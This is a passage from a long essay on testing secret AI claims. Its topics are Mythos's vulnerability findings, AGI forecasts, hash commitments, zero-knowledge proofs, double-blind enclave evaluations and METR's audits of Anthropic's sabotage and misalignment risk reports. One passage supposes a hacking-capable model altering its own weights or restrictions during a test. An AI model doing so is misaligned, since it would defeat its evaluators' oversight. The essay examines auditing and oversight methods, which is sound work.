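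In November an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 more vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers had confirmed five, all of low severity, and considered 36 "just bugs". They praised the quality of the reports but thought Anthropic's tool labeled problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. Anthropic had itself rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and didn't say which model it had used, so this result doesn't contradict its claims that Mythos found serious flaws.

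Mythos found more vulnerabilities in other software. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic published this figure, but Mozilla's engineers fixed the flaws, and they had little reason to spend time on flaws that weren't real.

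### Was Mythos unusually dangerous?

A model can find real flaws without being much more dangerous than its competitors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos and could test directly whether it was more dangerous. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of the institute's expert-level security tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to take over a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that this would take a person 20 hours.

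The simulated network had no defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos could attack a well-protected company. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had taken over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the earlier Mythos result on the first network but never completed the second.

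These different versions explain part of the argument about hype. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 tests and found that GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos that some people had used for their comparisons. The version Anthropic gave its partners was stronger, and Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

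Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Companies reported far more flaws after its release, but they had also started spending much more on looking for them. The security company AISLE reported that small public models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so this doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos.

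Anthropic's warning therefore held up better than its critics expected, especially on the model's ability to attack systems, which an outside body had checked, but it overstated how severe many of the flaws were. It is harder to settle whether Anthropic needed to keep the model from the public, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with Mythos in April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe, but GPT-5.5 was weaker than the version of Mythos that Anthropic withheld.

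### The 2019 forecast, seven years later

The organization in Taylor's account never provided anything like the 198 reviews. It forecast that AGI would probably arrive by mid-2039. That date hasn't come yet, but the forecast already looks more plausible than it did. A commenter on Taylor's account described long timelines as the dominant view among AI researchers and listed several leading researchers who had said AGI was far away, including Geoffrey Hinton, who now warns about AI.

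Some doubters have changed their minds. Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and writer, argued in 2019 that public enthusiasm for AI would inevitably crash and that useful research would lose funding as a result. Six years later she returned to the discussion and said she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. She now thought AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right that people were underrating it.

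She conceded only that AI had become useful and important, not that AGI would arrive by 2039. She suggested that "AGI" might have been the wrong way to describe what was coming, and she still thought some people made bad arguments for it. She didn't say whether the organization's secret reasons were good.

People could expect AGI by 2039 without secret reasons. Since 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had been predicting human-level AI by 2029, mainly from public trends in computing power. So if AGI does arrive by 2039, that will be only weak evidence about the organization's reasons.

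As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in 2019 a listener gave a 30% chance that the secret reasons were good. The listener gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2039 if they were good and a 50% chance if they weren't. AGI's arrival by 2039 would then raise the chance that the reasons were good to only about 41%. What has happened so far should move the listener less, because that arrival is still uncertain.

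The organization's reasons may have been good. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which became one of the main public arguments for short timelines. If the organization had noticed the same pattern in 2019, it had an excellent reason for its forecast, but that reason stayed secret for only a few months. It may instead have been excited about a technique that never worked, in which case its forecast could still come true through methods it had never considered.

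The organization could help settle this now by publishing the techniques that seemed promising in 2019. This would probably do little harm, since they have had seven years to become common knowledge or fail. But Taylor didn't name the organization, so outsiders don't know whom to ask.

### The warnings that nobody opened

These cases are too few to show how often such warnings are right. Suppose a reader counts Mythos as a success and the missile gap and GPT-2 as failures, and leaves out the 2019 forecast because its reasons are still secret. If the reader starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, one success in three leaves a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 7% and 81%. Counting Szilard's warning about the chain reaction as another success would change the range to between 15% and 85%.

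Even those ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the cases were a random sample. People remember these cases because they were famous and the evidence eventually came out. Whether the evidence comes out can depend on whether the warning was sound.

A speaker who withheld good evidence has a reason to publish it later and take the credit, while one whose evidence was bad may prefer that everyone forget the warning. If 30 out of 100 warnings were sound, and outsiders eventually saw the evidence for 60% of the sound warnings but only 20% of the others, they would see 18 good cases and 14 bad ones. They would conclude that more than half of such warnings are sound, when the true figure is 30%.

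Information hazards can also make outsiders underestimate how often warnings are sound, because a wrong idea is safer to publish than one that works. Suppose 30 of 100 warnings are sound, and outsiders see the evidence for 20% of the sound ones and 60% of the rest. They will see 6 sound warnings and 42 unsound ones, and conclude that only about one in eight is sound.

Nobody knows which effect is stronger for AI. For example, the public knows MIRI's closed research mainly as a project that its leaders say failed, and readers can't compare it with successful projects that stayed secret. Warnings that led people to prevent harm are also easy to misjudge, because a flaw that a maintainer fixes in time looks afterwards like one that no attacker would have used.

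Mythos shows that a company can profit from a frightening claim and still have good evidence for most of it, while in the missile gap case, government experts with access to secrets were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Estimating how often either happens would require a list of warnings compiled as they were made, including the many now forgotten.

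## How can a secret claim be tested without publishing it?

Voters waited years to learn whether the evidence for a missile gap was sound. Speakers who can't publish their evidence can sometimes let others test part of it sooner. The methods range from a carefully written statement to specially built computer chips.

### Publishing everything except the secret

In the 2019 discussion of Taylor's account, Richard Ngo proposed that forecasters with secret arguments publish their probability distribution for AGI, the share of it that rests on those arguments, and the rest of their reasoning in full. An invented statement of this kind, written in December 2026, might read:

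> I use "AGI" to mean AI that can do 95% of the jobs people now do entirely on a computer, as well as a typical worker and more cheaply. The table gives my probability that AGI will exist by the end of each year, and my estimate of what that probability would be without my two secret arguments. One is a test result that my employer won't let me publish, and the other is a technique that I think is dangerous to describe. All my other reasons are in the attached 30 pages.

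| By the end of | With the secret arguments | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 8% |
| 2031 | 50% | 30% |
| 2036 | 70% | 58% |
| 2046 | 85% | 80% |

The listener in the earlier examples gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years. The secret arguments raise the forecaster's odds for 2031 from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3. If the listener fully trusts the forecaster about how strong the arguments are, multiplying the listener's own odds by 7/3 raises the 10% to about 21%. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that the arguments are worthless, the result is about 15%.

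The table also shows that much of the disagreement between the forecaster and the listener doesn't depend on the secret arguments. Without those arguments, the forecaster would still be at 30% and the listener at 10%, and they can argue about that difference in public. Critics can look for mistakes in the 30 pages, as titotal did with the AI 2027 model. If the published reasoning is careless, the secret reasoning probably is too.

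A statement like this reveals a little about the secret arguments. They more than double the probability for 2028 but hardly change the one for 2046, so a rival could guess that they concern something that might work soon. The forecaster could hide this by giving figures for only one or two years.

Nobody can check the right-hand column, though, and an honest forecaster may get it wrong. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out can't easily set that knowledge aside when they judge how likely it had seemed. A forecaster who has seen a striking test result may likewise overestimate how clearly the public evidence points to AGI in 2031, which would make the secret arguments look less important than they are.

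The columns should move closer together if other people publish the same ideas. If a forecaster says in 2028 that the dangerous technique has now been published, they can name it, and readers can judge whether it deserved so much weight.

### Signs and bets

The forecaster could also name events that would change the forecast. Suppose the statement gives a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, a model on public sale will complete a software project that would take a skilled engineer three months. The forecaster will raise the figure for 2031 from 50% to 62% if that happens and lower it to 32% if it doesn't.

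Readers can check this for consistency immediately. The average of the two future figures, weighted by their chances, has to equal the present one:

0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 32% = 50%

If the forecaster had promised to lower the estimate only to 45%, the average would be about 55%. Someone who expects their estimate to average 55% in a year should already hold that estimate. A forecaster who can't name any event that would lower the figure has the same problem, because then no event could raise it either.

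A prediction meant to test a secret claim can reveal the secret, depending on which event it names. A rival who reads "I'll be less confident if nobody has combined X and Y by 2028" learns what to combine. Predicting a later result, such as what a finished model can do, reveals much less about how to build it.

Bets test whether a forecaster believes the forecast. Suppose the forecaster buys a contract from the listener for 30 cents that pays $1 if AGI exists by the end of 2031. If the forecaster thinks the chance is 50% and the listener thinks it is 10%, each expects to gain 20 cents. A forecaster who privately thought the chance was 10% would expect to lose 20 cents on every contract, so would have a reason to refuse. But the bet doesn't test the secret arguments, because a sincere forecaster would be just as willing to buy if they were bad.

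A small bet is weak evidence that a company believes its own forecast. If a frightening forecast helps the company raise $1 billion, losing a $10,000 bet on it is a minor expense. Employees may not be allowed to bet on what they know.

Long bets are also hard to interpret because they work partly as loans. In Yudkowsky's bet with Bryan Caplan, Caplan paid $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept if the chance of extinction is above 50%. But someone willing to borrow at 5% a year above inflation should accept if the chance is above about 6%. Yudkowsky's acceptance therefore doesn't show that he put the chance above 50%.

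### Proving a date with a hash

A forecaster who can't publish an argument now can still arrange to prove later that it existed. Scientists once did this with anagrams. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he explained that they stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, his law that the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force on it. But the same letters can often spell more than one message. Johannes Kepler rearranged Galileo's anagram about Saturn into a Latin sentence about the moons of Mars.

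A hash commitment does the same job much more securely:

1. The forecaster writes down the secret argument.
2. The forecaster adds a long string of random characters.
3. A public formula, called a hash function, turns the whole text into a short code.
4. The forecaster publishes the code somewhere that other people keep dated copies.
5. Years later, the forecaster publishes the text and the random characters, and anyone can run the formula again and compare the codes.

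With a good hash function, changing one comma in the text gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code, so the secret is safe. Nobody knows how to find two texts with the same code either, so the forecaster can't swap in a better argument later.

The random characters make a short text harder to guess from its code. Without them, a rival who suspected that the text was "AGI will arrive in" followed by a year could hash that sentence for every year this century and see which result matched the code. Adding 128 random bits would force the rival to try about 3 × 10³⁸ versions of each guess.

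If a text's hash matches the published code, the text is at least as old as the code. Because any text can be hashed, a match doesn't prove that the text is true or that anyone believed it when the code was published.

A forecaster could also cheat by publishing 20 codes in December 2026, each hiding a prediction that AGI will arrive in a different year from 2027 to 2046. If AGI arrives in 2034, the forecaster reveals the text that predicted 2034 and never mentions the other 19. Listeners can guard against this by asking forecasters to put all their predictions in one document, or to say how many codes they have published and when they will reveal them all. Neither rule helps much if the forecaster has published other codes under other names.

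If the organization in Taylor's account had published a hash of its reasons in July 2019, it could reveal them today and prove that it hadn't changed them since. OpenAI's researchers published evidence in January 2020 of how predictably language models improve, and outsiders would then know whether the organization had noticed this earlier.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic used hashes for software flaws it wouldn't describe. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes, some of secret reports and others of working demonstrations of attacks on targets such as web browsers, a smartphone's lock screen and the Linux kernel. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of telling the software's developers about the flaw. In July the hashes were still there, though the deadlines may not have passed.

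According to a footnote, the codes proved nothing about what was in the files, which "could be empty". The codes therefore couldn't settle the dispute over how serious the flaws were. They could only prevent Anthropic from later claiming that it had found something in April when it had found it in June.

By November Anthropic had a public ledger with thousands of these codes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each code corresponds to a file containing a flaw's location, a description, the steps for reproducing it and the severity ratings at the time. Anthropic first publishes the code and a date, adds the severity ratings once it has told the developers, and names the software only after the period for fixing the flaw ends. Readers can then download the file and check it against the code.

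Because the file includes the ratings, Anthropic can't quietly change them afterwards. If an outside security firm revises its rating, the ledger shows the new one beside the original. This is useful because the critics' strongest complaint about Mythos was that its findings were less severe than claimed.

Anthropic doesn't mention adding random text to the files. That probably matters little, since a rival would have to guess a long technical description word for word.

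The rules also make it harder for Anthropic to show only its successes. Anthropic never removes a code from the ledger, and it marks findings that it has withdrawn or that duplicate others. When it lowered three of its published totals in November, partly because of duplicates, readers could see the marked entries. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only a code and a date, and can't tell what the mistake was.

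The date is the weak point. Anthropic notes on its disclosure dashboard that the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the code. A skeptic should therefore ignore that column and rely on copies of the ledger that other people saved.

A code also doesn't force anyone to reveal the text on time. About three weeks after the ledger launched, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted 27 revealed findings and ten more that were still secret after Anthropic's 90-day limit. The ledger also left out the only flaw with a public catalogue number that Anthropic had named in April, though that flaw has since appeared on the dashboard.

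Garrity noticed several flaws that developers seemed to have fixed before Anthropic reported them. A hash can show that Anthropic had a description of a flaw by a certain date, but not that Anthropic found the flaw first.

### Showing the answer and hiding the method

Sometimes the speaker can publish a result that would be hard to get without the secret ability. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice, to a contest in which each set the other 30 problems. Fior's teacher, Scipione del Ferro, had taught him to solve one type of cubic equation, and Fior set only problems of that type. Tartaglia found a method shortly before the deadline, solved all 30 within a few hours, and kept the method to himself.

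Anyone could check the answers. In an easy equation of this type, the cube of a number plus six times the number equals 20. A reader who can't solve it can still confirm that 2 works, because 8 + 12 = 20. Thirty correct answers are good evidence of a general method, whereas one might be a lucky guess.

AI companies have published machine-checked proofs by models they hadn't released. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Readers can check such a proof without learning anything about the model's size, training data or design, though they also have to make sure that the theorem in the file is the one the company says it has proved.

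Even if the method stays secret, others learn that the problem can be solved. Tartaglia later wrote that he had worked so hard on the cubic because he had heard that Fior had a method. His own success then attracted Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, who got the method from him in 1539 by promising to keep it secret. Cardano published it in 1545, after learning that del Ferro had found it first.

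The contest was a fairer test than most AI announcements because Tartaglia's opponent chose the problems. A company that chooses its own can try 1,000 and publish the three that its model solved. Those three solutions still prove that the model can solve some hard problems, but outsiders can't tell how often it fails or how much each success costs. They would learn more if critics chose the problems and the company had to report every result.

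An output also doesn't show how much people helped produce it. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published two results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) describes both as products of Claude Mythos, then unreleased. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a weakened form of AES, a widely used encryption standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), the AES attack works on seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and needs an impractical amount of data, so nobody has to change their software.

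Anthropic released two technical papers and materials for reproducing the work, so cryptographers can test the attacks without using Mythos. But they can't tell from the mathematics whether the ideas came from Mythos or from people. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic says Mythos did most of the research itself, while people chose the direction, supplied computing power and checked the results.

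Anthropic also published some of the researchers' instructions to Mythos, which Willison (2026) thought were the best part. In one, a researcher complains that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In others, the researcher rejects easier targets and insists on something worth publishing. Mythos seems to have needed an expert who knew which problems were worth attacking and pushed it to keep trying. Someone who saw only the finished attacks might have concluded that the model could do this kind of research alone.

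### Zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing any other information, which is useful when publishing the answer would be dangerous. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak designed one for nuclear disarmament.

Under a disarmament treaty, inspectors may need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantling is a real warhead. They can't look inside, because the design is secret. One scheme compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

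The host country fires neutrons through the object at a grid of detectors, which count the neutrons that get through. These counts alone would form an X-ray-like picture of the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring it to the same total as the others. Suppose 300 neutrons would pass through a real warhead at one point and 450 at another. The host preloads those detectors with 700 and 550 counts, so both should finish at 1,000.

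If the object matches the reference warhead, every detector finishes at about 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If it is a fake that lets 400 neutrons through at the first point, the detector there finishes at 1,100. Chance usually changes a count of 1,000 by only about 32, so the inspectors would probably notice the difference.

A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit the fake. The host therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object being tested. A set loaded to suit the fake then has an even chance of being used on the reference warhead, where it will give the wrong totals. A host who cheats in ten rounds has about one chance in 1,000 of escaping detection.

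The inspectors learn only that two objects match, so a fake would pass if the reference warhead were an identical fake. The test also can't show that the country has no other warheads hidden elsewhere. The host has to load the detectors correctly, because a mistake could reveal part of the design. In 2016 Glaser, Goldston and colleagues tried the method on arrangements of metal cubes, not warheads.

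A mathematical zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such proofs exist for any claim whose proof a computer can check quickly. In principle, an AI company could prove that it has a valid proof of a famous conjecture without revealing any of its steps. It could also prove that it has a file that will crash a particular program, which is much more than Anthropic's hashes could establish. But the company would have to name the program, which would show attackers where to look.

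A zero-knowledge proof can't test the claim that there are good secret reasons to expect AGI by 2031. The proof needs an exact rule that a computer can use to check for success, and people who have read the same argument about AI timelines often disagree about whether it is good.

### Testing Gemini without seeing the questions

A secret model's abilities are easier to define than the quality of an argument, but testing them usually requires one side to trust the other. If outside evaluators send their questions to a company's model, the company can see the questions and might train a later model on them, even by accident. The evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but then the company risks losing control of it.

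On August 27, 2026, Google and several partners reported a test meant to protect both sides. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model. AVERI used questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had seen before to try to draw out help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, among other things. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

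In a test of one of its proprietary AI models, Google hid the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, from the evaluators. The evaluators hid their questions and the model's answers from Google, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is a nonprofit that makes the software that coordinated the test. Its earlier trial, in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK government's AI institute, used only public material: GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset.

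The questions and the model met inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips keep its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's operator can't read it. Before sending anything, each side needed to know that it was dealing with a real enclave running the agreed software. Trask and colleagues explain how the hardware can vouch for this:

1. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads.
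2. The chip signs the hashes with a key based on secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it.
3. Each side checks the manufacturer's certificate for that key. It also checks that the signed report contains a random number it has just supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
4. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to.
5. If everything matches, Google sends in the model and the evaluators send in their encrypted questions. The test runs only after both sides have approved the code.

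The code can be secret too, which makes it hard to approve. Google doesn't want to show how it runs its models, but hidden code might copy the questions and send them out. Under the proposed solution, each side can black out parts of its code, and a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. AVERI could then approve the code without reading the hidden parts.

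The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only approved functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted some code that it could not inspect or restrict. Trask and colleagues disclosed this gap and others.

| What AVERI had to trust | Why |
|---|---|
| The chipmakers had kept their keys safe | Anyone with the keys could forge a report |
| Google's hidden code didn't copy the questions | Nobody outside Google could check all of it |
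| The enclave's operating system matched its public source code | Outsiders couldn't rebuild an identical copy, because Google uses private keys to make each one |
| Google's verification service was honest | Google's own services signed and checked the report |

Three of these require trusting Google, the company from which AVERI was hiding its questions. Enclaves normally protect a customer from the company that owns the computers, on the assumption that this company won't conspire with the chipmaker. In the pilot, Google owned both the computers and the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google would have had to cheat deliberately to see them. That is still an improvement if the main worry is questions leaking into training data by accident. An evaluator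 who suspected Google of dishonesty would want another company's computers and an independent check of the report.

The public learned that the method worked but not how well Gemini performed. According to MINT Research, AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself, then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. If companies can decide which of these results to release, outsiders face the same problem as with the forecaster's 20 hashes. Trask and colleagues mention an AI company that tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the best score. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta. Agreeing before the test to publish the result would prevent this.

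The pilot also tested a very different model from the ones insiders were warning about in November. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was more than a year old, the cheapest model in its family, and small enough to fit on a single chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues list connecting enclaves across them as future work. They expected the hardware to slow the test by less than 5%, but the legal agreements and code reviews took much more effort.

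Outsiders also need to know that the tested model is the one the company uses. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that uses enclaves to let users verify that they are talking to a model that has passed an audit. Something similar might work for a company's internal models, but the company would have to run them in enclaves all the time, and it could still have a more dangerous model that it never submitted for audit.

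Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models skilled at hacking. They suggest that if a model altered its own weights or the restrictions around it, the hash would no longer match and the test would stop. This seems optimistic, because the system they describe hashes the software as it loads, and it isn't clear how it would detect changes the model made afterwards.

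### Why forecasts are harder to test

Even a perfect test of a secret model would leave an AGI forecast uncertain. In an earlier example, an engineer's report about an unreleased model raised a listener's forecast of AGI within five years from about 10% to about 32%. If a double-blind test then proved beyond doubt that the engineer was right about the model, the forecast would rise only to 40%, because the listener thought AGI would probably take more than five years even with such a model.

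An engineer may be certain that AGI will arrive by a given date, but a test inside a secure enclave can't show whether a 40% estimate should be 90%. That depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether the next training run succeeds and how hard the remaining problems turn out to be.

Secret arguments often contain claims about the present. If Vaniver's technologies X and Y work well together in a small model, an evaluator could confirm the improvement inside an enclave without learning what X and Y are. But a forecaster who expects AGI soon because of X and Y also has to argue that the improvement will continue in models thousands of times larger and that nothing else will hold those models back, and somebody has to read that argument to judge it.

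## Who can check a secret warning on the public's behalf?

In the 2019 discussion of secret timelines, Jessica Taylor suggested a way to judge an argument without publishing it. Alice explains the secret argument to Carol, whom Bob also trusts. Carol then tells Bob how sound the argument is without revealing it. Carol is an arbiter, a person or body that both sides trust to examine secret material and report a verdict.

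Commenters pointed out that very few people are trusted by everyone. They also worried that if a respected person confirmed a dangerous method worked, people who wanted to misuse it would start looking for it.

Taylor replied that Carol doesn't need everybody's trust, because a chain of people is enough if each trusts the next. A warning about the atomic bomb reached the White House this way in 1939. Franklin Roosevelt had no particular reason to trust Leo Szilard, but Szilard convinced Albert Einstein to sign a letter, and Alexander Sachs, an economist Roosevelt knew, delivered it. Roosevelt appointed a committee to look into uranium rather than simply taking their word for it.

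A verdict becomes weaker evidence as it passes through more people. In an earlier example with invented numbers, a listener raised his estimate of the chance that AGI would arrive within five years from 25% to 57% after the secret argument survived a good review. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Carol would approve the argument whatever she thought of it, perhaps out of loyalty to Alice. Her approval should then raise Bob's estimate from 25% to only 49%. If the verdict passes through three people, each with the same 10% chance of reporting approval regardless, his estimate should rise to only 41%.

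The worry about misuse is harder to answer, because whatever makes Carol's word convincing to Bob also makes it convincing to Alice's rivals. Carol can reduce the risk by not revealing whether a strong argument depends on, say, a new method or a chart of computing costs, so that rivals learn little about where to look. But Bob still has to know which claim she checked.

### What an arbiter needs

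An arbiter has to be competent to judge the argument, see all the relevant evidence, be independent of the person making the claim, and be free to report that the argument is bad.

An eminent reviewer may not be competent at a particular review. Yoshua Bengio reviewed the text of AI 2027, but titotal, who read the code, found many of the model's faults. If Carol would approve the argument 80% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, her approval should raise Bob's confidence in the claim from 25% to only 31%.

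The graphite measurements of 1940 and 1941 show why access matters. An honest, expert arbiter who saw only the German result would have reported that graphite wouldn't work in a reactor. The arbiter would have needed Fermi's result, or a sample of the German graphite, to find the mistake.

An arbiter can lack independence without taking the company's money. Someone who hopes to be invited back next year has a reason to be gentle, and so does someone whose friends work there.

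If a company can suppress bad reviews, its good ones are also weaker evidence. Suppose it commissions three independent reviews and publishes only a single approving one. If the claim is false, the argument has a 20% chance of passing any one review, but a 49% chance of passing at least one of the three. A listener who knows that the company does this should raise their probability for the claim from 25% to 40%, rather than to the 57% that approval from a single commissioned review would justify.

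### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, whose time-horizon measurements the AI 2027 forecasters used, has come close to playing Carol's part. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR also obtained non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

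METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Its staff saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers from Anthropic to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders couldn't see the removed passages, but METR could tell them whether those passages changed its view.

In May, METR (2026) also published a review of Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with crudely worded answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

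METR's verdict is more useful than simple approval or rejection. Someone told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have thought better of the company's argument than METR did, and someone told only that the argument was inadequate might have concluded that the model was dangerous.

Until recently, Anthropic could have stopped some of these reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the company's internal report.

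Anthropic agreed to different terms for a larger project. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it can't veto METR's conclusions.

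### What METR could tell the public

METR's most important verdict for timelines so far came three weeks later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI is speeding up AI research, which outsiders forecasting AGI have mostly had to guess.

METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, putting in about as much work as two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of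 the current acceleration.

The estimate of the speedup is uncertain. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was near 1.3 or 3.

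That range is wide for someone forecasting AGI. If AGI was six years away at the old rate of progress, it would be about four and a half years away at 1.3 times that rate and two years away at three times. This calculation assumes that the pace stays constant and that progress on well-specified tasks brings AGI closer at the same rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complicated real-world work.

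Readers also couldn't see most of the evidence that METR said was most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic had redacted it because, it said, the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

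Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributed the main estimate to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so they didn't all agree.

METR's access also showed that a true public statement could mislead. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the report's private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators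 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public report would have found this very hard to discover.

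### Is METR independent enough?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyze data. Critics are more concerned about personal ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked in a shared research center that also housed some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

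Gyges also objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave because it dislikes their findings. METR has no such legal protection, so it could lose future access after an unfavorable report.

This is a good argument against relying on METR to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but a weaker one against believing METR's findings. METR publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May, and Anthropic still gave it more access in October. Social ties can also bias METR toward alarm as well as reassurance, if its staff's friends at Anthropic are frightened.

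Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, proposed that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts. Cotra, whose AGI forecasts many people deferred to in 2022, helped with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Cotra argued that outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could judge the difficult scientific questions themselves and tell which evaluators were competent. Companies would also find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

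METR's November assessment fell well short of this ideal, through no obvious fault of METR's. Anthropic thought its competitors would benefit most from the same evidence that would have helped readers most.

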